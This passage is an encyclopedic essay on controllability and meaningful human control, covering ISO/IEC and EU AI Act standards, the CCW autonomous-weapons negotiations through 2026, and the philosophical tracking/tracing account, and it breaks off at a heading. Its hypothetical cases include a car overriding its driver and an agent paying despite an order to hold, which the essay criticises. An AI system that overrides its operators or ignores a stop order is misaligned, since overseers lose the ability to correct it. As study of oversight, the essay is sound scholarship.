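# Controllability and meaningful human control in AI standards

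## Standards, requirements and the words used for human control

In international AI standards, controllability is the property of an AI system that lets a person, or another agent outside the system, intervene in how it works. A stop button is the simplest case. Meaningful human control is a more demanding idea that comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Philosophers and treaty negotiators use the term for control good enough that people really direct what a system does and can answer for the results. An engineer who has tested a system's stop button may reasonably say the system is under human control, while a judge who wants to know why nobody pressed the button may say it isn't, even if they agree on the facts.

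They use one word for different things. The meaning that technical standards adopt matters because European law now relies on standards to turn its requirement of human oversight into something a company can build and an inspector can check.

### What kind of document a standard is

A technical standard is a document from a recognised body that sets out an agreed way of making, testing, managing or naming something. Paper sizes and screw threads are familiar examples. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a customer requires them. Most standards with worldwide reach come from two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. They run a joint committee for computing, JTC 1, whose subcommittee 42 (SC 42) handles AI.

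SC 42 publishes several kinds of document, which differ in how much agreement they need and in what they may contain. *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the procedural handbook for ISO and IEC committees, sets the rules. In its final vote, an International Standard needs two-thirds of the votes from participating members (the national bodies that have signed up to work in the committee) to be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes to be against. A Technical Specification needs only the two-thirds majority. Committees use it when the subject is still developing, or when they sought an International Standard but didn't get enough support. For example, suppose thirty participating members vote, nobody else does, and every vote against comes with technical reasons, without which it wouldn't count. A vote of twenty to ten would approve a Technical Specification but not an International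 Standard, because a third of the votes are against.

A Technical Report needs only a bare majority for approval, but it must be purely informative, with no requirements, recommendations or permissions. One being prepared in Europe explains how the standards for the EU's AI Act fit together. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes it as containing neither guidance nor requirements.

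The main international text on controllability, ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), is a Technical Specification. This type of document may contain requirements, but committees use it when they aren't ready to publish a full standard or couldn't agree on one.

Even a full standard may not have everyone's agreement. Under the Directives, consensus is the absence of sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned, and the committee's leadership judges whether such opposition exists. Objectors have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but they have no veto.

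### Shall, should and can

Within a document, the verb shows whether a statement is binding. Part 2 of the same Directives, which covers drafting, reserves "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. If a standard says "the system shall have a stop function", anyone claiming to follow it must include one. If it says "should", a manufacturer can leave the stop function out and still claim to follow the standard. "May" gives permission. "Can" only states that something is possible, so "an operator can stop the system within two seconds" describes a system but places no requirement on its maker.

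The drafting rules also keep requirements out of definitions, so a standard can define controllability without requiring systems to have it. A reader has to look for a "shall" after the definitions to find out whether the standard requires control.

Definitions still matter, and they may well spread further than requirements. SC 42 has a vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989, and committees drafting later documents can take terms from it instead of coining their own. National members may republish any ISO or IEC document as a national standard. The European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, can also adopt international texts under agreements with ISO and IEC. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, report that almost 33 per cent of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73 per cent of CENELEC's come from IEC. When the European Commission asks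 for standards to support a law, an existing international standard takes precedence unless it can't do what the Commission asked. A phrase chosen by one working group can therefore end up, years later, in a standard that supports a regulation.

The European Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a way to meet the AI Act's article on quality management. It rejected the standard, partly because "risk" means different things in the two texts. The Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), had already described the problem in general terms. According to the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, international work tends to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act is about the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. When a bank uses a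 scoring system to decide on loans, for example, the risks to the bank differ from the risks to a person it refuses. The word "control" is open to the same problem, since a company can control a system well enough to limit its own losses without protecting the people the system affects.

### How a voluntary text gains legal effect

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. The Act places its heaviest duties, including human oversight (Article 14), on high-risk systems, which are those that could do significant harm to people's health, safety or rights. Like EU product law since 1985, it states the goals and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission formally asks the European standards bodies to write these standards. The bodies draft them, invite public comment, vote and publish. The Commission then checks the result against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference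 to it in the EU's Official Journal.

That reference changes the standard's legal position. A provider (the party that develops a system and puts it on the market) who follows the standard then enjoys a presumption of conformity: the authorities accept that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. A provider who doesn't follow it is still within the law but has to prove compliance from scratch. For some high-risk systems, as Gornet and Maxwell explain, following harmonised standards also lets the provider assess its own product instead of going to an outside body. Following the standards is voluntary, but few companies are likely to decline. Gornet and Maxwell cite an Advocate General at the EU's Court of Justice who thought that no manufacturer would take the commercial risk of doing without them.

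In *James Elliott* (2016), the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing four paywalled harmonised standards. The Commission reads the second ruling narrowly, taking the view that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited in the Official Journal, so drafts and committee minutes can stay confidential.

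The JRC stated that texts containing only guidance and recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity. That rules out every Technical Report and any standard on oversight whose provisions all use "should".

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the whole process for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. It covers how a provider organises its own work and leaves other standards to cover what a person can do to a running system. Providers have more time than they expected to wait for those standards, because the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December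 2027*.

### Who writes the European standards

The committee responsible is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up jointly in June 2021. Its experts join through national standards bodies, which anyone can apply to join for a fee, which their employer usually pays. Seven Commission officials observe the work, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't vote or write the text. Consumer groups and trade unions also have seats, but Gornet and Maxwell point out that such associations have no official right to take part in ISO and IEC work, even when Europe later adopts the resulting standards.

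It is hard to tell how far industry dominates JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns on lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public can't see whom the experts work for. The Commission replied that, in a questionnaire the committee circulated in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But it also said that it holds no official statistics, and that the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each person. So outsiders can't check the figure, and a headcount wouldn't show who has the working hours to do the drafting. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how these standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to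 enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

In October 2025, with the work well behind schedule, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to hand six of its most delayed drafts to a small group of already active experts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

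Gornet and Maxwell argue that private committees should not settle questions of rights at all, however well balanced their membership. A standard can list ways of measuring fairness, but in their view regulators and judges should choose among them and decide how much unfairness is tolerable, because violations of rights depend so heavily on context. The Commission answers that it requests, monitors and vets every harmonised standard, and that the European Parliament and member states can lodge a formal objection afterwards. However, the Commission then decides what happens to the standard.

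Human oversight seems to fall on both sides of Gornet and Maxwell's line. The speed of a stop function can be measured, and a committee of engineers is the right group to specify it. It is much harder to call it a technical matter how much time a person needs before overruling a machine's decision about a loan. Yet the JRC expects the standards to include criteria for testing whether oversight works, with real people taking part where necessary, and it seems difficult to write such criteria without taking some view on how much time a person needs.

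### Four expressions for human control

Writers on AI often use the following terms as if they were interchangeable.

*Controllability* is a property of the machine. An escalator with a stop button is controllable even when the station is locked and empty. The ISO/IEC wording allows any external agent to intervene, so the agent can be a program that halts another program, rather than a human.

*Human oversight* means what people do around the machine and what the provider and the organisation using the system have arranged to make that possible. The JRC's examples include technical measures that make a system's decisions easier to understand, better interfaces for operators, and training. An attendant who watches the escalator on a camera is exercising oversight.

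*Human in the loop* means that the system prepares an action and then waits for a person to approve it, as when a bank transfer doesn't go out until a clerk releases it. When the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt, the usual phrase is "human on the loop", though many people say "in the loop" for both. The clerk counts as in the loop regardless of how well they judge each transfer, even if they release four hundred in an afternoon.

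The missing quality is *meaningful human control*, which concerns whether the clerk understood the transfers well enough to form an opinion about them, had the time and authority to refuse one, and could fairly be blamed for a bad one. The term has no settled definition, and accounts differ on whether the clerk must meet these conditions or whether a manager or designer further removed from the transfers could meet them instead.

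### An example: the invoice agent

These ideas can be compared in the case of a company that uses a software agent to pay its suppliers. A software agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps without waiting for instructions at each one. This one pays 2,000 invoices a day from the company's bank account. One employee is responsible for the agent and can pause it, approve payments, and revoke its bank credentials, the digital keys it needs for the bank to accept its orders. All three powers work as designed. The description doesn't specify how many of the 2,000 payments the employee looks at or how much the employee knows about the suppliers.

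## Meaningful human control in the debate on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

Most governments now use "autonomous weapon" to mean a weapon that finds and attacks a target without a person choosing it. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades. For example, a warship's crew can switch on a gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles, since a missile may arrive before anyone could approve the shot. In 2013 campaigners began pressing governments to explain how much more autonomy they intended to give weapons, and the phrase "meaningful human control" came from these campaigners.

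### Why a button isn't enough

Article 36, a small British organisation, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate. It takes its name from the treaty article that obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. In April 2013 Article 36 replied that the promise meant little until ministers explained what they counted as control, and it asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack.

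The word "meaningful" is meant to rule out cases where an operator presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, without knowing what set off the light or who is standing near the target. Nothing fires without the operator, but Article 36 argued that this person doesn't control the attack. The group wanted the people who plan and launch an attack to know about the target area, why the system proposed a particular object as the target, and what the weapon will do there. It also wanted a deliberate human act to start the attack, and people to be accountable for the outcome.

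The button in this example works perfectly, so no amount of testing it would reveal what is wrong.

### Information, time and context

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote a primer on meaningful human control in 2015 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They compared new weapons with ones that people already accept. Soldiers have long fired shells at places they couldn't see, and a definition that most existing weapons failed would be of little use for judging new ones. They settled on three conditions: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure the attack is lawful; and the weapon's makers have tested it, and its users have trained on it, well enough for control to work in practice. Under the last condition, even an attentive, well-informed operator can lack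 control if, for example, the weapon is used in fog and was never tested in it.

In a 2016 briefing paper for diplomats, Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes described human control as extending from before a war, in design and procurement, through the war itself, to afterwards, when people answer for what happened. Philosophers later developed this last part into a condition called tracing. Roff and Moyes called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the goal, the machine and its surroundings; and timely human action, including the ability of people to intervene while they can still change the outcome.

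In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the Geneva Conventions, put less weight on what the operator knows and more on limiting the weapon's task. It proposed limits on the types of target, on how long, over what area and at what scale the weapon operates, and on the situations of use, for example only where there are no civilians. It also wanted people to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. It called for outright bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

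The reason for the limits is that whoever launches an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when. What they knew at launch becomes less reliable the longer the weapon runs and the further it travels. A weapon that searches a patch of open sea for ten minutes will probably find what its user expected, but one that searches a town for a week may well encounter something its user didn't expect, such as a school bus. Tight limits partly make up for information and time that the operator won't have. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be a list of permitted suppliers and a maximum number of payments before the employee has to renew its permission. Those limits would restrain the agent even on days when the employee looked at no invoices.

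### The American alternative: judgment

The United States preferred its own wording. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A group led by Scharre drafted the directive, which dates from November 2012, a few months before Article 36's paper. The Pentagon kept the wording when it revised the directive in January 2023.

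Defenders of this wording like "appropriate" because the right amount of human involvement differs between a torpedo and an air-defence battery. They also think "control" is the wrong thing to require. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US delegation gave its own version of the button case, in which an operator controls every aspect of a weapon but approves its suggestions by reflex, exercising hardly any judgment. Conversely, a commander who checks the surrounding air traffic and then switches on an automatic defence has exercised judgment, even if nobody touches the controls again.

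Both sides therefore agree that an operator who only presses a button on a signal does not have enough control. They disagree less than their slogans suggest about what people must still be able to do after launch. The 2023 directive requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask the operator for more input. This comes close to two of the ICRC's limits. But the directive is Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself and which does not bind other countries.

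### The UN talks up to 2025

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight don't apply to these weapons, because the Act exempts military systems.

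In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability can't pass to a machine. The principles refer to "human-machine interaction" and don't use the phrase "meaningful human control". This interaction can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and its quality and extent should depend on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics.

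In 2023 the parties asked their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument", but did not settle whether it would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised between rounds. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists human control and judgement among the subjects of the November 2024 version. A year later, the group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

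Pakistan offered definitions of "judgment" and "control" in September 2025, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) in the Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21. It defined judgment as answering questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. It defined control as the ability to act on those answers by starting an attack, stopping one under way, or changing its method or target.

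The phrase "context-appropriate" left much undefined. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations in 2025 whether it allowed people to exercise judgment and control indirectly, before the system selects and attacks a target. If it does, careful programming beforehand might be enough, and the phrase would exclude far fewer weapons. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the draft called for human control but didn't clearly ban systems that lacked it.

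### The argument over word order

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In den Bosch proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that delegations spent much of an afternoon on this seemingly trivial change.

Israel supported the new word order because the old one could suggest that a person must keep controlling the system while it operates. Pakistan objected that "human" now described only the judgment, so the text could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that lawful use may require. Technical standards define controllability in a way that lets a program outside the system act as controller, which fits the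 British view more easily than the Pakistani one.

The dispute over word order reflected a larger disagreement about control after a weapon is activated. The chair's draft allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined that the attack's anticipated effects would comply with the law. Norway read this to mean that a decision before activation would be enough. It agreed that this is sometimes the case, but said the laws of war also require constant care to spare civilians, and therefore a new assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a commander could meet the requirement by making the determination in good faith, yet have no means of restraining the weapon afterwards. Its delegate distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act.

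Ireland proposed that people should remain able to put their judgment into effect throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway didn't think the wording required constant control, only that someone be able to apply a judgment to the weapon at any moment when the law calls for one. That seems a fair answer, but it leaves open the hard question of whether the law requires anyone to reassess during an eight-second engagement.

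The ICRC told the session that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, and not necessarily the weapon itself. Users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. A switch can help them do this, but so can choosing where and when to use the weapon. The ICRC supported neither constant supervision nor a single decision at the start.

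By then, the US had moved at least partly towards using the word "control". Pakistan's delegate recalled a US proposal that people should put their judgments into effect through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use.

### What the experts adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, though the official date is 4 September. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes paragraph 25 of the report, which covers any combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target, with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari points out that in a network of sensors and launchers, the parts that find, confirm and strike a target may change from one attack to the next, so it is not always possible to determine in advance which combination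 is the weapon. In such cases, it would be equally hard to settle in advance what a person must be able to control.

The adopted wording on the human role is "control and human judgment". The chair presented the report a week later, in the session covered by the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and said that both are required to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, along with measures for exercising them. The report also requires that people be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

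The text lost several provisions during the negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions. The group removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, so the final text no longer names most of the technical qualities that Roff and Moyes had put first. According to Hankyoreh 21, it also dropped a ban on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. Israel had argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment based on the available information, not foreknowledge of a weapon's effects, while the United States had called the ban redundant. The group also removed a limit on the number of engagements, which Norway had defended as a very practical way to keep results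 within the commander's intent.

Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record at a United Nations meeting that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. So a government can accept the words while denying that they change its obligations.

### The November review conference

The parties then had to decide at their review conference in November whether to negotiate a treaty. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee, had proposed a mandate to complete a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

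The conference ended on 21 November without a treaty mandate, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). It gave the experts two more years to "elaborate an international instrument" and put off deciding whether that would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted it.

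The original phrase is still in use, although it doesn't appear in the negotiated text. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the conference, called on states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". In August, the ICRC (2026) had attached more concrete demands to the phrase, asking for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and for a restriction to targets that are military by nature. That restriction would allow a tank as a target but not a house that soldiers are using, because the soldiers may have left and a family may have returned by the time the weapon strikes.

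### Does the phrase unite states only because it is vague?

The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof observed in 2016 that meaningful human control had broad support, but that states didn't agree on what it required. The 2026 talks are good evidence for her objection. In a September speech, Russia described human control as an important element in ensuring compliance with the law, but opposed any new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. If the phrase is broad enough to include that position, agreement on it shows little about what states think it requires.

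Delegates also used vague wording deliberately. The draft listed measures for exercising control, such as limits on targets, duration and area, but delegates disagreed over whether these were obligations. The ICRC considered all of them necessary. Israel wanted to write that measures "can include, where appropriate" the listed items, and Canada didn't regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. In the introductory sentence, the chair described the measures as neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway's delegate found "quite clever". A committee drafting an ISO standard would have to choose between "shall", "should" and "can".

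Crootof also defended some imprecision, because a treaty on new technology has to survive changes its drafters can't foresee. The laws of war already depend on imprecise standards. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and no treaty gives a number for "excessive". On this view, a treaty can set the standard of human control and leave armies, lawyers and courts to work out what it means for a particular weapon. The ICRC similarly said in September that the listed measures set no maximum area or duration and that their details will vary from case to case, but that some such limits must always apply.

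After more than ten years of discussion, Panama rejected outright the charge that "meaningful human control" was vague. Human Rights Watch cared less about the term than about how a treaty would describe the control it required, which seems right. A treaty that used the American word "judgment" could still require that someone be able to halt an attack when civilians appear, while one that used "meaningful human control" could require nothing after launch.

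The argument for a general standard holds only if practice gradually makes the standard more specific, so the deletions of September 2026 matter. After Russia, India and Israel questioned what terms such as traceability meant, a representative of the University of Nottingham defined it during the last session as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Without those records, investigators may be unable to establish what a weapon detected before it fired, or whether anyone could still have stopped it. States also keep most of their weapons reviews secret, so a court deciding what counts as sufficient control might have very little practice to go on.

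## The philosophical account: reasons and responsibility, 2018 to 2026

In 2016 a driver died when his Tesla, which was steering itself, ran into a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise as it crossed the road. Tesla said the driver had ignored several warnings to take the wheel. But the company had also sold him a feature called Autopilot, and he may not have understood how badly it could fail. The engineers knew more about its limits but weren't in the car, and it makes no sense to blame the car itself.

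If the driver and the engineers don't deserve the blame either, the crash creates a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create such gaps because their makers may be unable to predict what the machines will do. Robert Sparrow raised the same worry about autonomous weapons in 2007.

Such a gap can exist even when a court makes somebody pay. Under strict liability, the owner of a dangerous thing pays for the damage it does, however careful they were. Criminal liability usually requires more, including knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act differently. A government could appoint someone to take the blame for each machine, but that would be unfair to a person who had no real control over it, and prosecutors might struggle to convict them.

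Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. They may be right that somebody is always responsible, for instance whoever chose to use an unpredictable machine. But it can be impossible to find that person among the hundreds who helped build and run a system, and it seems better to give someone proper control beforehand than to argue about blame afterwards.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the control that would prevent responsibility gaps. Both worked at Delft University of Technology. Much of the later work on their account also comes from Delft, so the agreement among these papers is weaker support for the account than it appears.

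### Control over one's own actions

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven took their idea of control from the debate on free will. Some philosophers think people are responsible only if their choices escape the causes that produce everything else in nature. On that view, it is hard to see how people could remain responsible for a decision they hand to a machine. In a 1998 book, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued for a less demanding view, that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it, even if the action has ordinary causes.

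Guidance control depends on the mechanism that leads to the action, such as a train of thought or a habit. This mechanism has to be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that it can recognise strong reasons for or against acting, and act on them, in a wide enough range of circumstances. A person with agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help and know they ought to go out, but their phobia stops them, and would stop them in almost any other case. Someone who stays in out of laziness is different, because they would have gone out for a friend. The test is how the mechanism would work in other situations, even if the person has no power to bring those situations about.

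The mechanism also has to be the person's own. Brainwashed people may respond well to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. Fischer and Ravizza say that people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, people must believe, based on evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result.

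Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's main step was to count the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, so a general who sends out a drone acts partly through the drone. They adapted both of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions to systems that contain machines and many people. Responsiveness to reasons became "tracking", and ownership became "tracing".

### Tracking: does the system respond to the right things?

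To define responsiveness more precisely, they used Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which says that you know something only if your belief tracks the truth. Suppose you watch Federer win match point in the Wimbledon final, switch off the television and conclude that he is the champion. In fact, rain had stopped play and the BBC was showing last year's final, but Federer then wins this year's match too. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but it didn't track the truth, because you would have believed he had won even if he had lost.

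The same test works for a machine. Suppose a weapon's sensors report whether there are children at a target. The reports track the presence of children if two things hold:

- if there were no children there, the system would not report any;
- if there were children there, the system would report them.

Both statements are about what would happen, so a good record isn't enough to establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learns to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gets new pictures right, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would classify a husky in the snow as a wolf.

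Meaningful human control requires a system to track people's moral reasons as well as facts. If the figures at the target turn out to be armed men, the commander's reasons change, and the system's behaviour has to change accordingly.

For the company whose software agent pays 2,000 invoices a day, one relevant reason might be that the company should pay only for goods that have arrived. An agent that checks the warehouse records tracks this reason. Another agent might pay invoices from regular suppliers because it has learned that they are nearly always genuine. The two could make identical payments for months, but if a regular supplier billed for a delivery that never came, only the second agent would pay.

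A system can track the reasons of people other than its operator. A self-driving car should obey traffic law even if its passenger is in a hurry, and when it does, it tracks the reasons of legislators. Engineers can also help a system meet the condition by changing its surroundings. A car that can't cope with cyclists may still track the relevant reasons on a road closed to them.

### Tracing: does anyone understand it and accept responsibility?

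The idea of tracing starts from the example of a drunk driver. He may be too drunk to control anything when he crashes, but he is still responsible, because his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink when he knew he would be driving. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

The effects of an autonomous system can be traced to a designer, a manager or an operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

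Responsibility can extend beyond the pilot when an aircraft has a collision avoidance system, which swerves automatically when another plane comes too close. In an emergency, the pilot may find that the system leaves no way to do the right thing. But the pilot had a duty to check beforehand whether the system would allow it, or to have someone else check, and may be to blame for not doing so. The designers have a duty not to make such checks unreasonably hard. If the pilot did everything possible, responsibility may lie with the designers or with the people who inspected and maintained the plane.

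By the same reasoning, the employee in charge of the invoice agent ought to find out early whether one person can supervise 2,000 payments a day. If the company has made it impossible to find that out, a bad payment is more likely to be the company's fault than the employee's.

In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the person whose reasons count is also the person who owns the mechanism. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow these to be different people. A car could track the reasons of a parliament while its behaviour traces back to an engineer. This separation makes the account much easier to apply to large organisations, but it weakens the link with the control people have over their own actions.

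### Operating a weapon without controlling it

One of their cases shows that a system can be under meaningful human control without anyone operating it directly. A commander uses an autonomous weapon that she knows can't comply with the laws of war, because the attack will bring a military advantage. The attack is unlawful, but in their view it is under meaningful human control. The weapon responds to the commander's reasons, bad as they are, and she understands both the weapon and her own responsibility. She is guilty even if nobody steers the weapon after launch. The case also shows that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do terrible things.

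Now suppose that the commander means no harm and accepts responsibility for the weapon, but overestimates it because of poor training. The programmers know its limits but assume that moral decisions are the commander's job. No single person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, so it isn't under meaningful human control. Direct operation isn't sufficient either. A live video feed and a stop button would let this commander intervene, but they wouldn't solve the problem if the commander didn't know when to press the button.

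The legal scholar Mark Roorda argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control early and from far away, but they doubt that procedures alone are enough, because a commander can have an official duty to make a judgment without being able to make it. For example, a commander would have to judge how the weapon will behave in a particular place, whether anyone could switch it off in time and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

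### Near and distant reasons

People usually have several reasons for what they do. A driver turns right to leave the motorway, to get home, and to be rested for work the next day. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) arranged such reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what the system does. The intention to turn the wheel is at the near end, plans such as getting home are further away, and laws and social values are further still.

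Mecacci and Santoni de Sio developed the scale partly because they thought traffic psychology's notion of control was too weak. John Michon's well-known 1985 model divided driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvres and operational control of the vehicle. On a plain reading of the model, software can be in operational control of a car, and a person can count as in control merely by choosing the destination.

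The scale makes the 2016 crash easier to diagnose. The Tesla responded well to the driver's near reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car didn't respond to that. It couldn't detect the lorry, and it couldn't check whether the driver was ready to take over and, if he wasn't, slow down and stop at the roadside. A car with better automation would have responded better to his reasons. Meaningful human control can therefore increase with more automation and decrease when a person does more of the driving.

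As an example, they propose a simple rule for designers: follow the nearest reason unless it conflicts with a more distant one. In one invented case, Lucy insists on driving by hand in thick fog. Her car lets her until it detects a wreck ahead, then swerves around it because her plan to get home safely takes priority over her intention to keep going straight. In another, John comes to the same wreck and wants to drive on without helping. His car disables the pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and assist, because the legal duty to rescue takes priority over his plans.

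Lucy would probably be grateful, but John has plainly lost control of his car. If this is still meaningful human control, it is exercised by the lawmakers. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that people may reasonably disagree about which reasons a car should follow, and they don't insist on this particular policy.

The rule looks worse when applied to the invoice agent. If the employee orders it to hold a payment but company policy is to pay on time, the agent would pay anyway, because the policy is the more distant reason. It would obey the order only if it recognised a still more general reason behind it, such as not paying fraudsters. A stop button is unreliable if it works only when the machine accepts the reason for pressing it, so any rule that favours distant reasons would need an exception for stopping.

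### Actual reasons and good reasons

Since 2022, philosophers have also debated what kind of reason a system should track. Suppose the employee believes that a delivery has arrived and wants to pay for it, but the lorry never came. The employee's belief and desire form a motivating reason, which explains why a person acts. The fact that the goods are missing is a normative reason, a fact that counts for or against an action. An agent that tracks motivating reasons would pay the bill, while one that tracks normative reasons would not.

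Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write mostly about intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. The objection is that responsiveness can't have meant this in the original theory. Drug addicts who can't stop respond reliably to their motivating reasons, since they want the drug and take it, but their control is impaired because they can't act on the good reasons for stopping. If tracking is to get its appeal from theories of responsibility, the system has to track good reasons.

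This seems right as a reading of Fischer and Ravizza, but it makes tracking less useful for finding out who is responsible. In some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, good reasons are the same for everyone. If a payment would do harm, that counts against it for the employee, the designer and anybody else. A system's responsiveness to such shared reasons therefore can't identify one responsible person. Defenders of the account could deny that reasons are shared in this way, or they could go back to motivating reasons and justify tracking on other grounds. The most plausible solution is to use only tracing to assign responsibility.

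The change would also alter the result for the commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack. Her weapon doesn't respond to good reasons, so it would fail the tracking condition, even though she is obviously guilty. A system could then be outside meaningful human control without leaving a responsibility gap.

In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski draws on the theory of value and decision theory to argue that the framework has a critical gap in its use of reasons. Even good reasons may underdetermine what a system should do, meaning that, taken together, they don't single out one option. The invoice agent might have cash for only one of two overdue bills, one from a small firm that badly needs the money and one from a supplier the company can't do without. There may be no fact about which reason is stronger. In that case, telling the agent to track the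 relevant reasons doesn't settle which bill to pay, and somebody has to choose.

### Four properties for designers

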